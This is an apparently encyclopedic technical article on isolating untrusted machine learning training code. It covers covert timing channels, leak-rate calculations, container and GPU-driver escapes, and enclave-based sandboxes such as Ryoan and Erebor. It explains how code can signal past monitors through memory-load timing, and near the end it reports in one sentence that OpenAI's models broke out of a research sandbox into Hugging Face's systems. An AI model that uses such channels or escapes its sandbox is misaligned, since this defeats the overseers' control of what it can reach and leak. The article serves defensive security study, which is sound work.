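# Hardware isolation of untrusted machine learning workloads and the defence against covert channels

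## Untrusted training code and the problem of confining it

Hardware isolation of untrusted machine learning workloads is a computer security technique in which one computer runs training code that its user cannot vouch for, and a second, physically separate computer controls what may leave the first. It addresses the old problem of letting a program work on secret data without letting it pass the data on. Language models have made this problem pressing again, because training one takes a great deal of outside software and usually somebody else's hardware. Most of the difficulty comes from covert channels, which are paths that were not built for communication but that a program can still use to send signals, for instance by making a shared machine run slower and faster in a pattern.

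Suppose a company has a gigabyte of confidential records, such as insurance claims, and wants a language model that handles them well. It downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on those records. This takes more graphics processors (GPUs) than most firms own. According to *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model needs 3.25 terabytes of GPU memory, or more than 40 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The company therefore rents GPU servers from a cloud provider. To keep the example small, we assume it rents two. Each server is a host, meaning the machine that runs the training code, including its processors, memory and GPUs.

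Most of the software the company installs on those hosts was written by other people. Lee and colleagues list the layers: the Linux operating system and its drivers, CUDA (NVIDIA's programming layer for GPUs), NCCL (NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs), a training framework such as PyTorch, and further tools that split the model across machines, feed it data and log its progress. Some of this software is closed source, much of it changes quickly, and it has to run where the records are. An AI agent that writes its own experiment code adds more code that possibly nobody at the company has read. All of it is untrusted code, meaning software that must process sensitive data but may be faulty, compromised or malicious.

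Attackers got into this stack in 2026. On 30 April two poisoned releases of PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, appeared on the public Python package index. In their advisory, recorded in OSV as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maintainers say that the code harvests credentials, and they ask users to rebuild affected systems from a clean state. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, the second release followed the first by 13 minutes, and importing the library started a silent background process. In October attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes credential theft that begins when Python starts up. In November two malicious releases of Microsoft's own agent-framework package appeared.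 OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) traces them to the legitimate publisher's account, so checking the project's name and publisher would not have exposed them. All of these attacks targeted credentials rather than training data, but code in that position can generally read both.

Somebody has to receive what the code sends. If the host can open internet connections, the receiver can be anyone. The agent-framework malware, for example, posted the stolen data to a public web address. Once the company blocks such connections, the receiver must be close enough to observe the host in some other way. It could be an insider at the cloud provider, or a hacker with an insider's access, who watches traffic at a network switch. Lee and colleagues count the provider's thousands of developers and administrators as possible attackers, but not the provider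 itself, since a large cloud company would wreck its business by stealing from customers. The receiver could also be another tenant, a customer whose jobs share the provider's network and sometimes the same server.

### The path of one training step

Suppose, for simplicity, that each server uses one GPU and that each GPU holds a full copy of the model. In one training step, each GPU runs the model on a different batch of records and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and amount by which to change it. The records differ, so the gradients do too, and the two GPUs must combine them before updating their copies of the model, or the copies will drift apart. They do this with AllReduce, a collective operation, which is a communication step in which all the GPUs in a job take part. AllReduce combines data from every GPU, here by addition, and gives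 every GPU the result.

*Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses NVIDIA's implementation. In its ring version, k GPUs pass pieces of the gradient to their neighbours in 2k − 1 steps, so two GPUs take three. First, each GPU sends half of its gradient to the other. Next, each adds the half it received to its own matching half, keeps the sum and sends a copy back. Finally, each receives the summed half it lacks. Each of the two GPUs thus sends as much data as one whole gradient, which for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes in each direction at every training step.

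The data does not jump from GPU to GPU. *HOCCL* (2026) lays out the sending side of NCCL's route, and together with Hu and colleagues' account of the receiving side it gives this sequence for each chunk of the gradient:

1. The GPU's cores read the chunk from GPU memory and write it into a staging buffer. In what *NCCLZ* (2026) calls the common baseline path, this buffer sits in host memory, so the chunk crosses PCIe, the bus that links the cards in a server to its processor.
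2. The GPU notifies a proxy, a helper thread on the host's processor, that the chunk is ready.
3. The proxy writes a work order for the network card and signals the card to start.
4. The card reads the chunk out of host memory by direct memory access (DMA), without the processor copying anything, and transmits it over the cable.
5. The second server's card writes the chunk into host memory there, and that server's proxy arranges the copy into its GPU.

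If the GPU and the network card are attached to the same PCIe switch, the staging buffer can sit in GPU memory and the card can fetch the chunk from there, bypassing host memory. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA (RDMA is direct memory access between machines over a network). The host's processor is still needed, because the proxy has to set up the transfers. For small messages, NCCL sometimes uses a low-latency protocol that, as Hu and colleagues explain, requires the buffer to be in host memory.

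Untrusted code on the host can reach or put load on the GPU, bus, memory and proxy, which make up nearly all of this route, so it can affect when a legitimate chunk leaves the building. The traffic is also very repetitive, because a training run repeats the same collective operations for thousands of iterations, and this makes small delays easier to detect. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that watches for failing network links by timing the job's own transfers. It measured throughput with an error under 1.2% and sent no probe traffic. An eavesdropper will have a worse view than the library, which runs inside the job, but will still benefit from the repetition.

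### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described the general form of the company's problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and owns, and wants to prevent it from transmitting information to any program except its caller. In the fine-tuning case, the company is the customer, the training stack is the service, and whoever planted the bad package has the role of the owner. Lampson noted that leaks are harder to detect than wrong answers because a leak generally leaves no evidence.

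In the most direct leaks on Lampson's list, the service remembers the data until its owner next calls it, writes the data to a file in the owner's directory, or sends the owner a message. Lampson also lists less obvious leaks. The owner of a paid service must see a copy of the bill, so the service can encode information in the amount charged. A service that may only read files can still signal by opening and closing them, if the operating system stops others from writing to a file while it is open. A service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the pattern in the system's performance. Lampson expected this channel to be noisy and perhaps very slow, but wrote that a suitable code would still get the information through "no matter how small the effects", provided they were not zero.

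The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical, and the company cannot use it because the two servers have to exchange gradients and the company wants its model at the end. A weaker rule lets the program call other software that is either trusted or also confined. Something must then be trusted, and in 1973 that was the supervisor, the core of the operating system. Today, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold is called the trusted computing base (TCB).

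For the channels that remain, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer rather than the program determines everything that goes into them. The supervisor enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. If the overhead is too high, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

The supervisor can mask every channel only if it knows them all, and Lampson conceded that a rigorous way of finding them was unlikely to exist for a system of even moderate complexity. Twenty years later, Gligor (1993) concluded in the US government's handbook on the subject, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, that as long as a system lets programs share processors, buses, memory and other hardware, covert channels will appear however its designers specify the trusted software. For example, giving each processor its own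 cache reduces competition for memory but doesn't remove the channel, because two colluding programs can fill their caches and keep competing.

Since then, designers have given the supervisor's job to different components. Containers and virtual machines leave it to software on the host. Enclaves rely on the processor to protect a program from the rest of the host's software. The design in Lee and colleagues' paper moves the job to a data processing unit, a network card that is in effect a second computer. In each case, the sandbox is the guarded space, and the sandbox monitor is the component that decides what may leave it and in what form.

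### Overt, covert and side channels

An overt channel is one meant to carry data, such as a network connection, a file or a message. The agent-framework malware used one when it posted stolen credentials to a website. A monitor can control overt channels with ordinary measures, by blocking every destination except the partner server and the company's own machines, and encrypting the data sent to them.

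A covert channel is a path, not meant for communication, over which code inside the sandbox deliberately signals to a listener outside. Suppose the monitor has blocked every connection except the one that carries gradients, and has encrypted that one. The malicious package can no longer write anything a switch operator could read, but it can still delay some of the encrypted packets, and the operator can note which ones were late. The handbook's definition depends on the security policy because the same packet can be an authorised message to the second server and an unauthorised one to the person watching the switch.

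In a side channel, an attacker learns something from the incidental effects of a victim's honest program. *SLAC* (2026), a study of Apple's chips, describes a side channel in which a program on the main processor learns about work on the GPU by probing a cache that the two share. Before attacking real workloads, *SLAC* uses the same cache as a covert channel, in which the sender and receiver collude, to measure how much the cache can carry without the confounding effects of a real workload. Covert-channel figures therefore represent the favourable case for an attacker, but they are also realistic for a company running untrusted code, because the sender may be on the attacker's side.

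Covert channels also differ in what the listener reads. A storage channel carries information in values or sizes. For example, the code might put bits in an unused field of a packet header, or pad a packet to one of two lengths. A timing channel carries information in when things happen, and Lee and colleagues measured how easily code on a training server could create one. They sent 64-byte writes between two directly cabled machines and timed the round trip from outside the receiving host. The average was 6.06 microseconds when that host was idle and 8.75 microseconds when a program on it loaded its memory as heavily as it could, and the two sets of measurements hardly overlapped. The program sent no packets of its own and slowed the round trip only by interfering with the network card's access to memory. A direct cable with no other traffic makes the difference as easy as possible to detect,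 and switches and busy links would blur it.

Gligor wrote that, in theory, storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if the two programs synchronize using a clock instead of a shared variable. The distinction is still useful to a defender, because making every packet the same size does not control when they are sent. In 1973, Lampson used "covert" only for channels such as system load and listed storage channels separately. Later usage, including the handbook's, applies the term to both.

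### How fast a channel leaks

Since Lampson's fallback was to bound the rate of leakage, the defender needs a way to state that rate. The usual measure is capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information free of errors. For a channel that sends one binary digit at a time it is

C = R(1 − H(p))

where R is the signalling rate in bits per second and p is the probability that the receiver reads any given bit wrongly. H is the binary entropy function,

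H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives the share of each bit that the noise destroys. If p is 0, then H is 0 and the whole signalling rate gets through. If p is one half, H is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the receiver would do as well by tossing a coin. The formula assumes that errors strike each bit independently and flip zeros as often as ones.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) measures a covert channel between two GPUs in the same server, in which a sender on one signals to a receiver on the other through the host memory they share. At 50 bit/s, the receiver got 0.5% of the bits wrong, which gives a capacity of about 48 bit/s. Doubling the rate to 100 bit/s raised the error rate to about 9%, so the capacity rose only to 56 bit/s. The first transmission, before the channel had warmed up, had an error rate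 of 48% and so carried almost no information.

*PAGE404* (2026) describes a faster channel that exploits page migration, in which the hardware moves blocks of memory to where programs are using them. It ran at about 8,100 bit/s with 4% errors, or roughly 6,100 bit/s by the formula. The second figure is at best an estimate, because the error count includes lost and inserted bits, which the formula does not cover, and the message got through in only about half of all runs. Much faster channels exist where two processes share a single GPU. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports peaks of 20 to 44 Mbit/s, depending on the GPU model, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong.

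The harm a covert channel can do depends on how long it takes to leak a secret, which is the secret's size divided by the channel's rate. The company's hosts hold secrets of very different sizes: a 256-bit encryption key, a gigabyte of records (8 billion bits), and 70 billion model weights at 8 bits each (560 billion bits). The table uses round figures of 20 bit/s and 10 kbit/s for the slower channels, also includes the fastest one, and does not account for errors.

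| Secret | 20 bit/s | 10 kbit/s | 44 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 13 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 6 microseconds |
| 1 GB of records | 13 years | 9 days | 3 minutes |
| 70 billion 8-bit weights | 890 years | 1.8 years | 3.5 hours |

At 20 bit/s, the model weights are safe for practical purposes. So is the full set of records, which would take 13 years to leak, longer than any fine-tuning job runs. The key, however, would leak before anyone could react. At 10 kbit/s, a long job or a series of short ones could realistically leak the records, but the weights would still be mostly out of reach.

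The middle row somewhat understates the risk, because code inside the sandbox can read the records, pick out the ones worth stealing and compress them first. A single two-kilobyte claim file takes 13 minutes at 20 bit/s. If an insider at the provider already holds an encrypted copy of the records, the key alone, which leaks in 13 seconds, gives them the whole gigabyte. Replacing keys often is little help, since the new key leaks as fast as the old one and does nothing for data that the old one protected. It would be better to keep such keys off the host.

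The tolerable rate for a covert channel depends on the size of the secret it could leak. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers from the 1980s, classed anything above 100 bit/s as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit/s acceptable in most settings. At 1 bit/s, our gigabyte of records would take some 250 years to leak, but the key would take only a little over four minutes. The company therefore has to set its limit by the smallest secret on the host that it must protect.

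## Isolation by software on the host: containers, virtual machines and GPU drivers

The company has to close the overt channels first, because code that can open an internet connection doesn't need to signal by slowing down memory. Lampson assigned this task to the supervisor, and on most rented GPU servers it is still done by software running on the same host as the untrusted code. The usual choices are containers, user-space kernels such as gVisor, and virtual machines. They differ mainly in how much of the confining software's interface the untrusted code can use, and in how much an attacker gains from a single mistake in that software.

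### Containers and the driver beneath them

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes to which the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives a restricted view of the machine. Namespaces give the group its own process list, file tree and network interfaces, so the code inside cannot refer to anything in another container. A filter limits the group's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, send a packet or start another program. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker, the best-known container software, blocks a few dozen by default.

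All containers on a host share one kernel, which handles the remaining system calls. If the code behind any of these calls has an exploitable bug, an attacker can gain the kernel's privileges, including access to the memory of every other container. Namespaces then no longer protect the other containers, because the kernel enforces them.

Training code also needs a GPU, and NVIDIA's Linux driver adds a second large body of code that runs inside the kernel. A container with a GPU gets access to device files, through which programs send the driver commands called ioctls. For each ioctl, the system-call filter sees a command number and a pointer to some data. The filter can check the number but can't read the data, which determines much of what an NVIDIA command does. In practice, a filter that lets the GPU work leaves most of the driver exposed.

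The security company Quarkslab found two bugs in NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules and used them to read and write kernel memory from an unprivileged process. The company notes that unprivileged users can reach most of the driver's commands. Similar bugs keep turning up. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes one that affected four branches of the Linux driver, and an advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists another Linux driver bug with a severity rating of 8.8 out of 10.

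The software that sets up a GPU container can also have exploitable flaws. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects a new container to the host's driver, and some of its helper programs run with root privileges (full administrative control). *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (The Hacker News, July 2025) reported a flaw, with a severity rating of 9.0, that let an attacker run code with those privileges. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, named it NVIDIAScape, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8. A year later, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reported that attackers could still exploit it at multiple "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs.

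### A second kernel in between

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host kernel. This second kernel is an ordinary program that reimplements most of Linux's system calls. When untrusted code tries to open a file, gVisor handles the request and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host kernel. An attacker who breaks gVisor gains control of a process with few permissions and needs another bug, in the host kernel, to get further.

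gVisor protects the host much less when a workload uses a GPU. It cannot reimplement NVIDIA's driver, so it forwards the commands it recognises to the real driver in the host's kernel. If the driver mishandles one of these commands, the untrusted code can exploit the bug much as it could from a plain container.

The checking is also hard to maintain, because NVIDIA changes the format of the commands from one driver release to the next. KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), an interview with the engineer Landon Clipp, who built such a platform, explains that Google has to update gVisor for every driver release and supports only a handful of GPUs. Its conclusion that gVisor doesn't work for GPU workloads seems too strong for a customer whose GPU is supported. But when NVIDIA publishes an urgent fix, even that customer may have to wait until gVisor supports the new driver.

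### Virtual machines with a GPU of their own

A virtual machine has its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, uses processor features to keep each guest in its own part of memory. Untrusted code can take over the guest's kernel and still be confined. It can reach the hypervisor only through a few special instructions and through virtual devices, such as a disk or network card that the hypervisor imitates in software. A bug in one of these imitations can let the code escape and threaten every virtual machine on the host.

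Small virtual machines reduce this risk by imitating fewer devices. Amazon's Firecracker, for example, offers its guests only a handful of simple ones. Kata Containers runs each container, or small group of containers, in a virtual machine, so customers can still supply ordinary container images. GPU users benefit less from small virtual machines. Amazon built Firecracker without a way to give a guest a real device, and Clipp's platform combined Kata with QEMU, a much larger program that can imitate many kinds of hardware.

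The hypervisor gives a guest a GPU by passing the whole card through to it. NVIDIA's driver then runs inside the guest, and the host needs no NVIDIA driver for that card. The GPU reads and writes host memory directly, at addresses the guest's driver supplies, so a malicious guest could supply the addresses of another customer's data. The IOMMU, a hardware unit between the devices and memory, blocks such access. For each guest, it holds a table of permitted addresses that the hypervisor fills in. It translates every address the GPU presents and refuses any that the table does not contain.

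This makes a driver bug much less useful to the attacker. In a container, the bug can give the attacker control of the whole host, but in a guest with its own GPU it gives control of only the guest's kernel. To get out of the guest, the attacker still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, a mistake in the IOMMU's tables or a weakness in the GPU's firmware.

Two cards on the same PCIe switch can bypass the IOMMU and exchange data directly, as they do in GPUDirect RDMA. If the cards belong to different guests, the operator has to configure the switch to send this traffic through the IOMMU, which generally makes it somewhat slower.

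Providers that split one GPU among several guests also give up part of the protection, because NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager must then run on the host to share the card, and guests can attack it. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records a flaw in this software that could let a malicious guest overflow a buffer and possibly execute code. eSecurity Planet describes another that could let a guest compromise the hypervisor.

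### Dividing the links between GPUs

Large training servers typically have eight GPUs, joined by fast NVLink connections that run through their own switch chips. Data on these links bypasses the host's IOMMU. If a provider gives four GPUs to one customer and four to another, software has to program the switches so that each customer's GPUs can reach only one another.

NVIDIA's program for this is Fabric Manager. On Clipp's platform it ran in a trusted service virtual machine, separate from the customers' own. That virtual machine is part of the trusted computing base for every customer on the server, because an error in the partitions could connect one customer's GPUs to another's. The operator also needs to know which physical GPU each guest has been given. According to KubeFM, the PCIe wiring differs between Supermicro's servers and NVIDIA's own, so a map made for one could well be wrong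 for the other.

Virtual machines with GPUs are also awkward to run, which gives a provider in a hurry good reason to settle for containers. NVIDIA's standard tools for Kubernetes, the software that many providers use to manage containers, need a driver on the host, so they fail once the driver has moved into the guest. Clipp's eight-GPU virtual machines at first took more than 30 minutes to start. Newer kernels and a different way of attaching the devices brought this down to minutes.

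### Network filters on the host

Suppose the company's code runs in a container or virtual machine, and the only traffic that should leave is the gradients going to the other server. The usual tool for enforcing this is a packet filter in the host's kernel. Clipp used Cilium, which loads small programs into the Linux kernel to check packets and bases its rules on the identity of the workload that sent them. Rules based on IP addresses break more easily because a container's address can change whenever the container restarts.

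A sidecar proxy is a helper program that runs next to the workload and receives all its outgoing traffic from the kernel. It can inspect and encrypt the contents and keep a log before sending anything on, which makes it a simple sandbox monitor.

The packet filter and the sidecar both depend on the kernel beneath them. The kernel controls which packets the filter examines and which connections go to the sidecar, and it can read the sidecar's memory, including its encryption keys. Untrusted code that takes over the kernel can delete the filter's rules, or leave them in place so that nothing looks wrong and send packets around them. A filter inside the guest therefore can't be relied on once the guest's kernel is compromised. If the provider runs the filter on the hypervisor's side, it keeps working when the guest is compromised, but it is still vulnerable if the hypervisor is compromised.

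Renting bare metal, a whole physical server with no provider hypervisor, does not solve this. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier AI labs rent bare-metal clusters because they do not trust the isolation that neoclouds offer. For our company, bare metal would remove other tenants from the server, but the company's own kernel and driver would be the only software on the host confining the untrusted code. A single bug in either could let that code escape.

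When training traffic uses RDMA, the kernel does not handle the packets, so the gradients bypass any packet filter or sidecar that relies on the kernel's network software. The rules for this traffic have to be in the network card or the switches.

On InfiniBand, a type of network common in GPU clusters, partition keys determine which machines can see each other. Nanos and colleagues describe two clusters whose providers had misconfigured these keys. On one, the researchers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, and the names revealed other customers. On the other, their four servers could not reach each other with the network's own ping tool, yet the researchers could discover 80 machines.

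### Tests and breaches in 2026

Nanos and colleagues work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds. From April to July 2026, they extensively tested 32 clusters that 25 providers had given them for this purpose. They used only ordinary configuration mistakes and flaws that were already public, some for more than three years.

In the worst case, several tenants shared the control software of one Kubernetes cluster. The installed software was more than two years out of date, and the network rules did not block unwanted traffic by default. The testers took an afternoon to build an attack that ran code in another tenant account, which they also owned. A company that sells access to language models was using the same infrastructure, so an attacker might have been able to read its customers' prompts and alter the answers.

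Another provider had given the testers' monitoring dashboard a credential that could read the logs and metrics of every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency. On at least one host, the testers also found an open management link to the data processing unit, which is supposed to enforce network rules on the customer. A customer with root privileges could use such a link to access the unit.

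The article picks out frightening cases, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. In every case, the testers either received written confirmation that the provider had fixed the problem or verified the fix, and no case ran past the 90-day deadline they had set.

Soon afterwards, criminals breached a live cloud run by NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest providers, which published a breach notice on 6 December 2026. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), which summarises BleepingComputer's reporting on the notice, says that attackers exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to breach containers in the company's Gwangju region and installed malware. NHN Cloud also found signs that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud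 Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, the attackers compromised a container first and hypervisors later.

The first recorded intrusion attempt was on 29 November. NHN Cloud discovered the breach on 5 December, according to 차 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 '연쇄 경고등'*, a report in the Korean business daily Herald Business. The notice did not confirm any leak of personal data, but on 8 December the payment service NHN Payco, a customer of the cloud, confirmed that it had lost the details of about 5.7 million individual members and 360,000 merchants. The details included names, phone numbers, bank account numbers and, for some members, national identity numbers. NHN Cloud believes that the intrusion spread from Gwangju to its data centre in Pangyo, and so reached a customer's data in a different building from where it began.

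NHN Cloud has not named the driver version or the flaws, or explained how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors. NVIDIA had published five high-severity driver bugs on 30 September, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used any of them. 차 mentions a suspicion that the attackers used an AI-based penetration-testing tool. As of 9 December, the company was still investigating the extent of the damage.

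AI agents can find such routes by themselves. Nanos and colleagues describe how, in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated research environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### How far patching and layers go

Most of the weaknesses that the SemiAnalysis testers used had a published fix. Providers could have stopped many of the attacks by installing fixes quickly and following the documentation, but few did. Only a handful had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the rest patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers join NVIDIA's embargo programme, whose members learn about flaws before publication and so can have patches ready. Smaller hypervisors also help because they have less code that could contain bugs.

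Layers of isolation are useful as long as they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a working container escape on one day in ten and a working virtual machine escape on one day in a hundred. If the two flaws are unrelated, the attacker can get through both layers on one day in a thousand. In the SemiAnalysis tests of the toolkit flaw, the testers escaped from the container and gained root privileges, but only on the virtual machine around it. They did not try to escape from the virtual machine, so the test did not measure its strength, but an attacker with only the toolkit flaw would have had to stop there. By contrast, gVisor adds little protection against a bug in the GPU driver, because it forwards commands to the same driver that a plain container would use.

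Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST also calls for "multi-layered security architectures", according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The draft makes operators, tenants and model owners jointly responsible for security in shared data centres, but puts more emphasis on the operators. That emphasis is sensible, since a tenant cannot patch the provider's hypervisor.

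A reasonable arrangement for our company would be a patched virtual machine with a whole GPU passed through to it, and network rules enforced outside the guest. This would probably have defeated the poisoned packages of 2026. For example, the network rules would have blocked the agent-framework malware's upload. The company would also need an enclave to protect against a malicious administrator at the provider, who controls the hypervisor and can read the guest's memory.

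### Bugs and leaks

Even if the kernel, driver and hypervisor are free of bugs, the IOMMU's tables are correct, and the only traffic that leaves is encrypted and addressed to the other server, the malicious package can still load the host's memory heavily at some moments and lightly at others. Lee and colleagues found that heavy memory load delays network traffic, so somebody watching the cable could read a message in the delays.

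In this case, the untrusted code used only its own memory, and the rules allowed every packet that left. No software failed, so the provider has nothing to patch. Giving each tenant a whole GPU isn't enough either, because GPUs in the same server still share host memory, which is all the cross-GPU channel described earlier requires.

The company should still deal with bugs first, because they leak data much faster. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor and has a 10-gigabit network connection can copy the gigabyte of records in under a second, while a slow covert channel would need years. But even a slow channel can leak a key in seconds, including on a fully patched server. To prevent this, the provider has to stop sharing the component that leaks or hide the component's effects. Software on the host can try to hide them by sending packets on a fixed schedule, but it shares a processor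 and memory with the untrusted code, which may be able to make it miss that schedule.

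## Sandboxes inside processor-protected enclaves

An enclave protects the company's records from a dishonest administrator at the provider, who could otherwise read them through the hypervisor. The processor prevents all other software on the host, including the operating system and hypervisor, from accessing the program or whole virtual machine inside the enclave. But an enclave does not stop the training code inside it from leaking the records, so researchers have tried putting a sandbox inside the enclave.

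### What an enclave protects

Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. In all three, the processor encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to memory, using keys that the host's software cannot read. A confidential virtual machine has to communicate with the hypervisor and devices, so it marks some of its memory as shared and uses that memory only for data that outsiders may see.

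Attestation gives the company evidence that a rented machine works this way. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of its initial contents, and the hardware signs the result. The company checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, agrees on an encryption key with the enclave and only then sends its records. The hash identifies the code but doesn't show that it is trustworthy, so the attestation will still be valid if the company itself installed a poisoned package.

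*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one-way isolation. The operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, but the program inside can still put secrets in its system calls and hypervisor calls. That is acceptable when the customer trusts the program, but our company does not, and the malicious package would be inside the enclave with the unencrypted records.

### Ryoan

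Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, added the missing direction of protection. They had in mind services such as spam filters and health analysis, where a customer sends data to a company's secret code and trusts neither the company nor the cloud it runs on. Ryoan puts that code in a sandbox and puts the sandbox in an SGX enclave. It handles a request as follows:

1. The customer uses attestation to check that the enclave contains the genuine Ryoan sandbox. Ryoan in turn checks the signature on the untrusted code.
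2. Before loading the code, Ryoan disassembles it and rejects it if it could reach memory outside its own area or make system calls directly.
3. The code sets itself up, for example by loading a virus database. It may use files and the network at this stage because it has not yet seen any of the customer's data.
4. Ryoan reads the customer's entire input over an encrypted connection. From then on the code cannot make system calls to the host, and Ryoan gives it temporary files and extra memory inside the enclave instead.
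5. When the code finishes, Ryoan pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the length of the input, then encrypts and sends it.
6. Ryoan destroys the code's memory or restores it to its state before the input arrived.

Without the last step, a spam filter could store a password from one email and leak it gradually while processing later ones.

Ryoan's threat model covers covert channels through software interfaces, such as the order and arguments of system calls and the sizes of messages. It excludes channels through hardware and execution time. Ryoan still limits leaks through execution time, because the code sees each input once and can choose its finishing time only once per request. If the sandbox allowed eight finishing times, the code could leak three bits per request. A single fixed finishing time would close this channel, but Hunt and colleagues left that for later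 work, partly because timing is hard to control without the operating system's cooperation.

Ryoan increased the running time of its four test applications by 27% to 419%. These figures combine measurements with emulation because the processor features Ryoan needed were not yet on sale. The rule that code must process each input once and then keep nothing from it is a bigger obstacle for our company, because training goes through the same records many times and has to retain what it has learned.

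### Chiron, Hecate and Erebor

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) adapted Ryoan to training. The untrusted code specifies the model's design and supplies the data in batches. A standard machine learning framework, which runs in the same enclave but outside the sandbox, compiles the design and trains the model. Several enclaves can train a model together by exchanging parameters through a server that runs in its own enclave.

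This exchange could become a covert channel if its timing depended on the data. Chiron therefore sends messages of fixed size at a fixed rate, whether or not a training step has just finished. The main drawback was lower accuracy, because enclaves often worked from out-of-date parameters. In one test with eight enclaves and a small image-recognition model, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.1% when the enclaves exchanged parameters once per average training step. It rose to 86.7% when they exchanged them three times as often. Excluding the effect of the fixed schedule, Chiron made this training 4–20% slower than without protection.

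Like Ryoan, Chiron blocks channels through system calls but leaves those through caches, memory pages and execution time out of its threat model. It also adds timing channels, since the untrusted code can, for example, encode a secret in the number of training steps or the total training time. Hunt and colleagues estimate that these could leak dozens of bits. That is too few to reveal a claim file, but several runs could together leak a 256-bit key if each leaked a different part.

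Chiron's assumptions fit our company poorly. It trusts the machine learning framework because the code is public and many people have examined it, but the 2026 attacks poisoned public packages of this kind. It also had no GPU support, and the SGX processors of the time offered only 128 megabytes of enclave memory, about a thousandth the size of one copy of the company's gradient.

Confidential virtual machines removed the tight memory limit. *Hecate* (Ge, Kuo and Cui, 2022) puts a second hypervisor inside one, under the customer's control, and runs an ordinary virtual machine on top of it. AMD's processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels, so the customer's hypervisor can access all of the confidential machine's memory while the inner machine can access only its own part. The customer can run old operating systems unchanged and put a firewall around them. The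 inner machine reached 57–85% of the throughput of a normal virtual machine.

Hecate's threat model assumes that attackers may take over the inner machine. It excludes side channels and does not mention covert ones. Whenever the inner machine needs its hypervisor, control passes first to the provider's hypervisor, which forwards the request. The provider's hypervisor can therefore count and time these requests, and code in the inner machine can influence their number and timing.

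Erebor deals with such requests more strictly. It adds a small security monitor to the kernel of a confidential virtual machine and strips the rest of the kernel of instructions that could override the monitor. Once a customer's data is in the sandbox, the monitor kills the sandbox if it attempts an ordinary system call or a hypervisor call. The only exception is a controlled channel for input and output, and the monitor pads all output to fixed lengths. The cloud provider doesn't have to change anything. *Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) describes a related system for AMD processors. That system filters system calls and slowed two benchmarks by about 5% and 10%.

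Erebor's threat model covers data hidden in the arguments and frequency of system and hypervisor calls, but excludes timing and hardware channels. Its overhead was 4.5–13.2%, and was highest for a seven-billion-parameter language model answering prompts. Erebor supports only programs that run on the CPU and answer requests within one virtual machine, whereas our company needs GPUs and a connection between two servers.

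### Why timing channels remain

An enclave's memory is private, but it runs on shared hardware, so code inside the enclave can still signal through a shared cache. With SGX, the operating system also manages the enclave's page tables, which record where each block of memory is, so it can work out which four-kilobyte page the enclave is using, but not what the page contains.

On an ordinary cloud server, the company has to trust the hypervisor and mainly fears other tenants. With an enclave, it no longer has to trust the hypervisor with its data, but it must now treat the hypervisor as a possible receiver of covert signals. The hypervisor is a more capable receiver than another tenant because a hypervisor or operating system can generally interrupt the enclave at any time and take measurements in between, which another tenant cannot do.

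Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, showed how much such a listener can learn even when the code in the enclave is not malicious. They ran a small neural network with 11 inputs in an SGX enclave and acted as an attacker with full control of the operating system. Using a tool called SGX-Step, they interrupted the enclave after every instruction and recorded which memory pages it used.

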